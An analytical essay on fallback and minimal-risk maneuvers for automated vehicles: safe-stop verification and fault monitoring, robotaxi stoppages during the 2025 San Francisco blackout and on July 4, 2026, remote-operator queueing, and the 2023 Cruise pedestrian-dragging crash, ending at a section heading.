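| 0.5 s delay, braking at 8 m/s² | 21.6 m/s |

A car with better equipment can therefore drive faster, and a maker that saves money on backup brakes should accept a slower car. Planning to brake at 8 meters per second squared also allows a higher speed, but it gives the driver behind less time to react.

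The 40 meters also have to stay clear until the car stops, which takes 4.5 seconds from 16 meters per second. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 meters per second covers almost 7 meters in that time, so someone now on the sidewalk could be in the lane before the car stops. The prediction in step 1 shortens the usable distance to allow for this. A gentler fallback takes longer, so the predicted areas grow and more proposals fail the check. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between the comfort of the fallback and how often the car has to use it.

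A hill has a similar effect to a partial loss of sensing. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car with a target speed of 15 meters per second approaching a crest, where its view shrinks from 50 meters to 15. They compared three versions of a planner:

- The first ignored the hidden road. It kept its speed and could not stop in time when a stationary car came into view.
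- The second had a safety filter that checked each plan against possible hidden cars. After two seconds it braked hard, whether or not there was a car, and on an empty road it then accelerated sharply until the filter stepped in again.
- The third accepted a plan only if a safe stop could follow it. It slowed down before the crest, needed no emergency braking, and could still stop for the hidden car.

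This was a single scenario on one lane with perfect detection of everything in view, so it illustrates the method more than tests it. Still, the second planner's behavior is a good reason to build the fallback into the planning as well as the final check.

### What each fault leaves possible

The best available stop depends on which part has failed. The pairings of faults and stops below are based on the parts each maneuver uses, and they assume a single fault.

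| Fault | Maneuver still possible | What a better stop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, partial | A stop in the lane or on the shoulder, if the remaining sensors cover the route | Overlapping sensors of different types |
| Perception, total | The stored stop, within road already known to be clear | A separate set of sensors with its own power supply |
| Main computer | The stored stop, carried out by another controller | A second computer that can plan a new route |
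| Steering | Braking in a straight line, or along a gentle curve if some steering force remains | A second steering motor with its own controller |
| Brakes | A longer stop using a second brake circuit, the drive motor or the parking brake | A second brake system strong enough for the planned stop |
| Main power supply | Whatever the backup supply can run, for as long as it lasts | A backup supply sized for the whole maneuver |
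| Radio link | Any maneuver, if the automated driving system (ADS) can handle the road; otherwise only what another onboard system can do | An onboard system that can stop the car safely without the link |

Zheng and colleagues describe a fallback called "Blind Safe Stop" for a car that has lost all external positioning. It uses only the wheel speeds and the steering gear angle. They also describe a planner that computes a stop with limited steering force. If the computer is only late, *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests using the latest safe trajectory, or one from a separate controller that only stops the car. If the automated driving system (ADS) itself has failed, the car can't perform a full minimal risk maneuver (MRM) and has to rely on its failure mitigation strategy.

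Redundancy is the most robust protection, according to Zheng and colleagues, but it adds cost and weight. The logic that switches between the main and backup systems can also fail. Duplicates help only if they don't share a weakness. Two computers on one power supply will both fail if it does, and low sun may blind two identical cameras at once.

### Deciding that something has failed

A fallback is useful only if it starts in time. A health monitor can trigger it by comparing a component's behavior with its expected behavior. The monitor is a program or circuit that may check that a computer sends its regular signal, that the wheel speeds agree with the motion the cameras measure, or that brake pressure follows the brake command. The car can use these checks to work out which functions remain, rule out maneuvers that need a lost function, and choose the least risky maneuver left.

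Many safety methods assume that the car detects a fault instantly. Zheng and colleagues point out that real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, like a sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration. The monitor may then react late, or switch back and forth between normal driving and the fallback. One remedy is to widen the safety margins steadily as the sensor data become less certain. This avoids a sudden switch, but it fails if the car's uncertainty estimate is too low.

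A monitor can also be too sensitive. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a fast monitor catches 99% of these faults but raises a false alarm every 100 hours. About ten of every eleven stops are then unnecessary. A slower monitor, which waits for three bad readings in a row, raises only one false alarm in 1,000 hours but catches 95% of the faults. Over 1,000 hours, the slower monitor avoids nine needless stops and misses 0.04 more faults. The fast one is better only if a missed fault does more than 225 times as much harm as a needless stop. This could be true on a quiet street, where a needless stop does little harm, but it's less likely in the fast lane of a highway.

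Waiting for more readings also lowers the highest safe speed. If it adds 0.2 seconds to the delay in the 40-meter example, that speed falls from 16 to 15.3 meters per second. A milder first response, such as slowing down while the monitor gathers more readings, makes a false alarm less disruptive without giving up the early warning.

### Tests of fallback planners

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at speeds of up to 15 meters per second. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and the fallback stopped the BMW just in front of a foam car in its lane. In another, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that cut in and braked. In a third, it moved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. Verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds in these three experiments, and the BMW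 remained safe in all 127.

Pek and Althoff also ran the check on recordings of a human driver in dense traffic near Munich, treating the driver's inputs as the proposed plan. In the drive with the most interventions, the check approved 6,056 of 6,157 plans, or 98.4%. They judged 47 of the 101 rejections justified, most often because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms. Of these, 33 occurred because the program had no right-of-way rules and predicted that other vehicles would turn in front of the car. In another 14, it failed to find a fallback even though the situation was safe.

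The hundred rejections in a drive of about 23 minutes add up to only about 23 seconds, because the program checked a plan roughly every 0.2 seconds. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have cut the car's speed by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers wouldn't notice this immediately. That seems optimistic, since from 14 meters per second it would mean braking at about 2.4 meters per second squared.

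*Policy Library CBF* (2026) tests a car that can choose among several fallbacks on a slippery road. At 10 meters per second (36 kilometers per hour), the car had no failures when it could either brake or change lanes, while every version with a single fallback failed in at least 14% of trials. The calculation took about 6 milliseconds per control step. Another method also had no failures but took 494 milliseconds, which is too slow for a car that has to react within half a second. These results don't show how either method would perform at highway speed.

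Pek and Althoff's experiments tested the car with bad plans and awkward traffic, but not with broken parts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests with randomized faults and analyzes 30 runs that still failed. In all 30, the monitor had triggered the fallback, but the fallback wasn't good enough, so better detection alone would probably not have prevented the failures. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of them, and a persistent fault to 18.

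Shinde and colleagues propose recording, for each injected fault, how long the car took to detect it, start the fallback and stop, and where it stopped. Engineers can then compare the fallback they designed with the one the car achieves on a given road. A car designed to stop on the shoulder may only be able to stop in its lane where parked vehicles block the shoulder. Shinde and colleagues also want success rates reported with their statistical uncertainty, which matters because these tests are small. Even 300 injected faults without a failed stop would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 99% of such stops succeed.

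### When the assumptions fail

Pek and Althoff's guarantee covers "legal safety", which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident while other road users obey the traffic rules. If a collision happens anyway, they argue, the car's maker can show that somebody else broke a rule. This may settle who is liable, but it doesn't protect the people in the collision. Dropping the assumption that a driver will obey a rule once the driver has broken it helps when the driver has been on the wrong side of the road for several seconds, but it comes too late when a driver swerves across the center line at the last moment.

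Legal behavior can also fall outside the predicted areas if the settings are too narrow. In the BMW experiments, the program's predictions covered pedestrian speeds only up to 2 meters per second, which a running child easily exceeds. They covered acceleration and braking by other vehicles only up to 5 meters per second squared. A car ahead traveling at 13.9 meters per second would stop in about 7 fewer meters if it braked at 8 meters per second squared instead of 5. Wider settings would cover these cases, but the predicted areas would grow and the car would reject more plans.

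The proof also assumes that the car detects everything in its field of view and that its brakes perform as planned. On ice, where the car might decelerate at only 1 meter per second squared, stopping from 15 meters per second takes 120 meters instead of 36. A car may also misjudge an event it detects, as the Cruise robotaxi misjudged its collision in October 2023, and choose the wrong maneuver. A driver inside the car can also disrupt the plan by taking over partway through. In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) found that drivers intervened mainly because they preferred a different maneuver.

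When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff leave following vehicles out of the check because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. This is the check's largest gap, because many drivers follow too closely, and a fallback that passes every check can still lead to a rear-end collision. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines this hazard for remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when the radio link drops, which a driver following closely can't anticipate.

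A planner could reduce the danger by using all the clear road ahead. Suppose two cars are traveling at 12 meters per second, 12 meters apart, and the driver of the second takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the second has to brake at 6 to avoid hitting it. If the first car has 40 meters of clear road and starts braking after 0.5 seconds, it can brake at 2.1 instead, and the second needs only about 2.6. The gentler stop is better here, as long as nothing enters the road ahead during the extra time it takes.

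### Blind stops and lost radio links

The simplest fallback for a lost radio link is to brake in a straight line. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that a stop made without analyzing the surroundings should not be called a minimal-risk maneuver. Such a stop may end in a minimal-risk condition, as may any other maneuver, but minimizing risk requires some estimate of the risks. The article cites BSI Flex 1886, a guide to remote operation, which calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

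A blind stop may be the best option left, but whether it is called an MRM affects approval. Germany's new regulation on remote driving requires a function that performs an MRM without specifying in detail how it must work. If a blind stop qualifies, a manufacturer could meet the requirement with a system that simply applies the brakes.

The argument is less clear for a stored stop. The car also carries this out without sensing its surroundings, but it analyzed them shortly beforehand. It seems reasonable to count the stop as an MRM if that analysis still covers the moment when the car stops, and to treat it as blind otherwise. Remote driving has a similar technique, the free corridor, in which the car must always have enough clear road ahead to brake if the link fails. The 40-meter calculation and the problem of the driver behind both apply directly to it.

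The fallback is harder to provide when a remote operator helps a car through a place its ADS can't handle. Suppose the ADS stops at a construction site and an operator drives the car through, but the link fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A second mobile network makes losing the link less likely but can't rule it out, because the manufacturer doesn't control the towers or how busy they are.

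The article proposes allowing remote driving only where the car can perform an MRM by itself, using a separate, dedicated system. ISO 23793-1 instead treats the MRM as a function within the ADS. A separate system makes more sense at the construction site, because it only has to find a safe way to stop, not drive the whole route. But it still needs sensors that can recognize workers, barriers and temporary lanes. Where it can't recognize them reliably, the rule would prohibit remote driving in some of the places where the ADS most needs a remote operator's help.

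## Robotaxis that stop in traffic

Robotaxis also depend on remote operators, who usually advise the car instead of driving it. A car that cannot determine how to proceed generally stops and requests help, Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025). It may block a lane while it waits. During a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

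### Why the car is standing there

A driver stuck behind a robotaxi can't tell why it has stopped, but the reason determines what will get it moving again:

| Reason for the stop | What the car can still do | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk maneuver (MRM): the automated driving system (ADS) breaks off the trip | Often drive, unless a fault prevents it | A repair, better conditions or a decision to resume |
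| Waiting for advice | Drive normally once it has an answer | A reply from a remote operator, or a change in the scene |
| Loss of power | Nothing that needs the drive motors | A tow truck or a charge |

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such incidents, reports that several robotaxis pulled over because of a storm in Austin, Texas, and that some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Pulling over was the response their designers intended, but these cars did so in poor places.

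A car that has stopped to wait for advice isn't clearly in a minimal risk condition, because it is normally meant to continue its trip once it gets an answer. A rule about where a minimal-risk maneuver may end might therefore not cover a car that waits for advice in an intersection, even if it waits there for ten minutes.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, avoids this problem by counting "stoppage events". These are stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help, whatever the reason. But in a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) points out that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. Some of the stops may be waits at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle.

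### The San Francisco power outage

The outage began with a fire at an electrical substation and darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo says the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

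Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point, so there were almost two long stops per car on average. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

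Waymo hasn't disclosed how long the stops lasted. If they averaged two minutes, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and the true figure could be several times that. Not all of this time blocked traffic, because Waymo's count includes stops unrelated to dark signals, and its retrievals include cars parked out of the way.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo blog post quoted by Stanford CIS. There was therefore at most about one long stop at a dark signal for every four crossings. That supports Waymo's claim that the cars could usually handle the signals, but it is still far too many stops for a city whose traffic lights are out.

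### Why the answers slowed down

A fleet that copes well with occasional questions can jam quite suddenly, because all its cars share a limited number of operators. Let $N$ be the number of cars on the road, $T$ the average time a car drives between requests, $c$ the number of operators and $s$ the time an operator spends on each request. When all the operators are busy, they answer $c/s$ requests per minute. If each car waits an average time $R$ for its answer, the fleet sends $N/(T+R)$ requests per minute. In a steady state these rates are equal, so

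$$R = \frac{Ns}{c} - T.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the operators have time to spare and the wait is short.

With 40 operators, 800 cars and 30 seconds per request (illustrative numbers), $Ns/c$ is 10 minutes. If each car needs help once an hour, it gets help almost at once. If a blackout makes each car need help after every 5 minutes of driving, the average wait rises to 5 minutes and the cars spend half their time stopped.

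In March 2026 Waymo told city supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One operator for about 43 cars may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help together, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. Koopman told Fortune that the events were an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, which is consistent with this explanation.

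The order of the answers matters too. Photographs from the outage showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and the Stanford CIS article suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told a city hearing that if the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026)). In a line of five cars, answering the third achieves nothing until the first two have moved.

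### Blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses

The city's account comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transit agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking the city's Muni transit vehicles, one of which lost 41 minutes. Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo car hindered an emergency response:

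- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- At 5:14 p.m., an ambulance set out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m., firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another one. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

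The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours starting at 8 a.m., so the three documented cases amount to about one call in 270. SFMTA believes the records miss many incidents, because crews put emergency work ahead of paperwork. The ratio also doesn't measure how much a delay harms a patient. One patient's ambulance came 40 minutes late, and SFMTA doesn't report what happened to that patient.

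The backlog of requests that Waymo cites can't explain the substation case, which happened more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Even when a fleet is working well overall, one of its cars can stop in a very bad place.

Too few people were available to answer the hotline, just as too few were available to help the cars. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. They had already had trouble with the hotline on June 8, 2025, when they made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

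Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but left cars on the road. Waymo also told its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). These later stops were deliberate, unlike the waits at dark signals, and some cars probably made both kinds of stop that evening.

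Waymo told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its later filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while SFMTA counts at least four incidents in which they moved one or more cars. This small gap suggests that neither Waymo nor the city had a complete record of who moved which cars.

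### Empty batteries on the Fourth of July

Just over six months later, on July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered in the north of San Francisco to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and traffic leaving the area came to a standstill. Waymo cars were stopped in travel lanes in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that one line of them blocked Edie Road, a key connecting road.

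Waymo said many of its cars drove away when the congestion cleared, while others ran out of charge as they idled and needed a tow (KQED, *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown*, 2026). Some may also have been waiting for advice they couldn't get. Many people in the area lost cell service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't request help (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026).

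Accounts differ on how many cars were involved. Waymo said "several" but declined to give a number. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number at around a dozen. One witness told ABC7 San Francisco that about 20 got stuck, and the caption of a photograph KQED published gives more than 30 in a single parking area. The reported durations are even less precise. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that people saw cars standing for up to 20 minutes and that clearing them all took several hours.

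The jam trapped Muni shuttles as well as private cars, according to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie. It is hard to say how much of the jam was Waymo's fault. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, blamed the stalled cars. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymo cars from the streets during major events, but he called them only one part of a "stew of bad things". An SFMTA director said the transport system couldn't handle that many people.

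An electric car uses power even when it stands still. Suppose its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, and it has 10 kilowatt-hours left. It can wait for a little over three hours, after which it can't drive even if the road clears. An empty battery is much easier to foresee than most faults because the company can calculate when each car will run out. The company can then withdraw the car while it can still drive. In a traffic jam the car may have nowhere to go, so the company would have to decide before the crowd starts to leave.

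Lurie's letter also mentioned reports that the manual overrides for public safety crews "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). A working override lets a firefighter drive a car that can still move, but not one with an empty battery.

### North Beach and the Austin shooting

Much less is documented about two other well-known events. In August 2023, about ten cars belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighborhood with narrow streets. Tandon and colleagues, drawing on a filing by the city, write that the cars clustered in the travel lanes and couldn't clear the road, blocking access to the neighborhood. They don't say what triggered the stop, how long it lasted or how the street was reopened.

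The trigger is unknown, so these cars may have been carrying out an MRM, waiting for advice or suffering from a fault. The timing suggests a shared cause, such as a lost network connection or a failed central service, because ten cars are very unlikely to develop separate faults at once.

The Austin case involved a single Waymo car and followed a shooting in early 2026 that killed three people and put 14 in the hospital. Tandon and colleagues, citing local news coverage, report that the car stalled in the middle of the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. First responders then steered it out of the way by hand. The survey does not include the reason for the stop or its length, so the delay could have been seconds or minutes, and there is no basis for saying that it changed any patient's outcome.

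### What federal investigators concluded about Cruise

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, had opened an investigation into Cruise eight months before the North Beach stop. The investigation, PE22-014, dealt with two complaints: that Cruise's cars braked too hard and that they became immobilized in traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the two-page summary that closed the case in August 2024, treats the two complaints very differently.

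NHTSA analyzed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured someone and involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, without considering whether the braking was appropriate, so a car that stopped hard for a child would count too. Dividing 10 by 7,632 therefore doesn't give the crash risk of an unnecessary stop.

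Cruise responded with a recall on August 9, 2024. It covered unexpected braking when the ADS mispredicted the path of a road user following closely behind, lost sensor precision because that road user was so near, or reacted wrongly to a supposed danger ahead. Cruise updated the software in all its US cars and gave NHTSA data showing fewer hard-braking incidents afterwards.

NHTSA found that the risk from an immobilized car depends heavily on where it is stopped and how visible it is. The car's automatic hazard lights make it more visible. None of the incidents NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury, which is good evidence that drivers would not constantly run into stopped robotaxis.

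The summary doesn't give the number of immobilizations NHTSA reviewed or the miles the cars had driven, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. It also doesn't include how long the immobilizations lasted. The recall addressed only braking. NHTSA measured harm only by crashes and injuries, so it didn't count delays to ambulances. The investigation didn't determine how often robotaxis block emergency services, how much this affects patients, or what companies should be required to do about it.

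### The survey "When Stopping Fails"

Tandon and colleagues start with the disruption instead. Their survey lists 11 incidents or recurring problems from 2022 to 2026 and assigns each to one or two parts of the driving system. Perception recognizes what is around the car, planning decides what to do, and control carries it out.

| Part that failed | Entries in the survey |
|---|---|
| Perception | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
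| Planning | Cars pulled over in a storm but partly blocked traffic |
| Control | About ten cars stopped together in North Beach; a car that police had pulled over for driving without headlights briefly moved off |
| Perception and planning | A delivery robot blocked a fire truck; a Waymo car obstructed the emergency vehicle in Austin |
| Perception and control | A car drove away from police officers; a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian |
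| Planning and control | Cars stopped suddenly and caused accidents; a car blocked police on their way to a mass shooting; cars repeatedly stopped in travel lanes |

The survey collects useful examples but can't show how common any of them is. Tandon and colleagues chose the 11 cases from news reports, city documents and a 2024 hearing in the California legislature, which supplied five of them. News reports are more likely to cover a blocked ambulance than an uneventful stop. They acknowledge that the sample is small and blame the lack of a central reporting system. They say they aimed for a representative sample of problems between people and automated vehicles, but choosing cases this way can't ensure one.

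The classification is also less reliable than it looks, because deciding which part of a system failed usually requires the company's data. The survey gives no trigger for the North Beach case. Waymo attributed the bottleneck in the December outage to a shortage of timely answers from people, which isn't a failure of perception, planning or control. An engineer who relied on the table might improve the car's software and leave the call center unchanged.

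The survey wrongly describes the Cruise dragging of October 2023 as a sudden stop that caused more harm. According to the crash record, the car stopped and then moved off again with the pedestrian underneath. The error makes the crash look like evidence against stopping, when it is evidence against moving again too soon.

Tandon and colleagues propose that cars learn to understand the people who direct traffic. They cite a neural network that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. The tests used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, and the network's performance in smoke, in bad weather or with the person partly hidden is unknown. Some commercial robotaxis already respond to gestures from traffic police, according to an independent review cited in their survey.

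The car has to recognize the gesture and also decide whether to obey the person making it. A prankster in a yellow vest, for example, doesn't have a firefighter's authority to wave it through a red light. The survey therefore suggests that perception should pass on estimates of both what the gesture means and whether the person is entitled to give it. The planner could then follow clear instructions from a clearly identified officer and ask for help in other cases.

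The same approach could work for speech. Researchers have built datasets that pair spoken-style instructions, such as "pull over at the curb", with images of the street, and trained models to turn the instructions into a path. The researchers mostly assume that the instruction is valid. Tandon and colleagues want the car to check first that it is feasible, lawful and safe, which seems essential for any car that strangers can instruct.

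These abilities would have helped more in some of the four events than in others. In Austin, a first responder might have waved the car aside without climbing in. During the outage, a police officer at a dark intersection could have directed cars through it without involving a remote operator. On July 4, gestures could not have moved a car that had an empty battery or was surrounded by traffic.

### The city's complaints and Waymo's replies

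San Francisco's main complaint is that its emergency crews have to deal with stalled robotaxis, which it considers the companies' job. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct a stalled car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and may have to move the car themselves. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo agreed that it relied too much on first responders to remove its cars and apologized for the disruption during the outage.

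Waymo argues that its cars should wait for an answer at a dark signal because crossing at the wrong moment could cause a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company also cites data showing that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. If the data are right, they are a strong argument for having the cars on the road. They don't show that any particular stop was necessary, since a car could be just as safe while sending fewer queries.

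The second defense is that such stops are rare. Waymo says in its filing that it provides tens of thousands of trips a day in California, but that figure covers the whole state on ordinary days, so it can't be used to calculate how often cars stopped during one afternoon in part of one city. The filing doesn't include a rate per mile. Waymo made an exception in disclosing the number of stops on the day of the outage, and it continues to treat the stoppage data in its quarterly reports as confidential. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

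SFMTA wants the number, duration and location of these stops made public so that the city can plan for an earthquake or a larger blackout. The request seems reasonable, since the stops happen on public roads where anyone can see them, and the figures would help Waymo's case if the stops really are rare.

Waymo's third reply is a list of changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so they send fewer requests. According to Smart Cities Dive, it promised a software update to help the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". SFCTA reports that Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

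In the queueing formula, the regional marking increases $T$, the time between requests, so it should shorten the wait for everyone. It is probably the most effective of the changes, because hiring enough operators for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. But Waymo hasn't published a before-and-after comparison. Its preparations after the previous emergency weren't enough to prevent the July 4 jam, but that jam doesn't provide a comparison either, since the traffic lights were working and the cars got stuck for other reasons.

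### The pressure to clear the lane

Politicians have responded by proposing fines and stricter rules. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they can "keep people moving" before deploying cars at major events (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would hold companies accountable for their hotlines and for training first responders (KQED, *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, 2026).

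Better hotlines and training have little downside. Fines are harder to get right because they reward a company for moving its car quickly, regardless of why it stopped. A company can avoid fines by keeping its cars away from emergencies and answering questions faster, as the city wants, but also by having its cars or remote operators spend less time checking that the way is clear.

A robotaxi that stays stopped too long brings angry drivers, videos and calls from the mayor within minutes, but moving one without a proper check usually harms no one, so that mistake is easier to miss. Suppose that skipping the check saves 5 minutes per stop, and that in one stop out of 10,000 a person is lying hidden in front of the car or under it. Over 10,000 stops, the company would prevent more than 800 hours of blocked traffic and run over one person on average, and until the first such collision its records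 would show only shorter delays.

Some stops need more checking than others before the car moves again, and the car often has enough information to tell them apart. A car waiting at an unlit traffic light, with a clear view and no sign that it has hit anything, can reasonably go as soon as an operator confirms. If the car has registered an impact, it should stay where it is until somebody has established what it hit, even if traffic is waiting behind it.

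## The Cruise pedestrian dragging of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. The robotaxi registered an impact and stopped, then moved off again after about 0.05 seconds. It drove another 20 feet (6 meters) with her trapped underneath to reach a better place to stop. This minimal risk maneuver (MRM) was meant to reduce the danger after a crash, but it increased it.

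Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both with California's Public Utilities Commission, with much of Exponent's technical analysis blacked out. Exponent's measurements are the best available because it inspected the car, studied its recorded data and questioned Cruise's engineers, though Stanford CIS describes the firm as known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Koopman mostly accepts the measurements but disputes Exponent's judgment of how well the car performed.

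### The sequence of events

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting in the right-hand lane at a red light at Market Street. A Nissan Sentra was to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove across the intersection toward a crosswalk on the far side. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

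The times below count from the moment the Cruise car's front bumper touched the pedestrian. The times and speeds come from Exponent, except for the first two speeds, which Koopman read from Exponent's graphs.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph |
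| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
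| 1.78 | It comes to a standstill | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to a slipping wheel | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop | Moving |
| 8.8 | It reaches its final position | 0 |

The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at about 30 kilometers per hour and dragged her at up to 12 kilometers per hour. Less than 12 seconds passed between when a Nissan first hit her and when the Cruise car made its final stop. The police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault.

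### How the software lost track of the pedestrian

The car's automated driving system (ADS) first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the car hit her, and it tracked her correctly as she crossed. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan, and from 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, those paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the ADS compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route, and neither conflicted with it. Because the ADS didn't check whether the Nissan might hit her, it couldn't predict that she might land in front of the Cruise car.

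The ADS had trouble tracking the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her and she tumbled over its hood and roof. Within a second it was recognizing her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise vehicle reached her. It braked because it had detected occupied space ahead, but it had not identified what was there. Koopman argues that a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away must still be nearby, and that the software should have taken this into account when the sensors lost track of her.

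The pedestrian was also lying low and close to the front bumper, where the Cruise car's own body hid most of her from the lidar sensors that its collision detection relied on. Only one raised leg, bent toward the neighboring lane, remained in view, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

A left-side wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it never classified or tracked them. Better use of the car's existing sensors might therefore have been enough.

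### How the car chose to pull over

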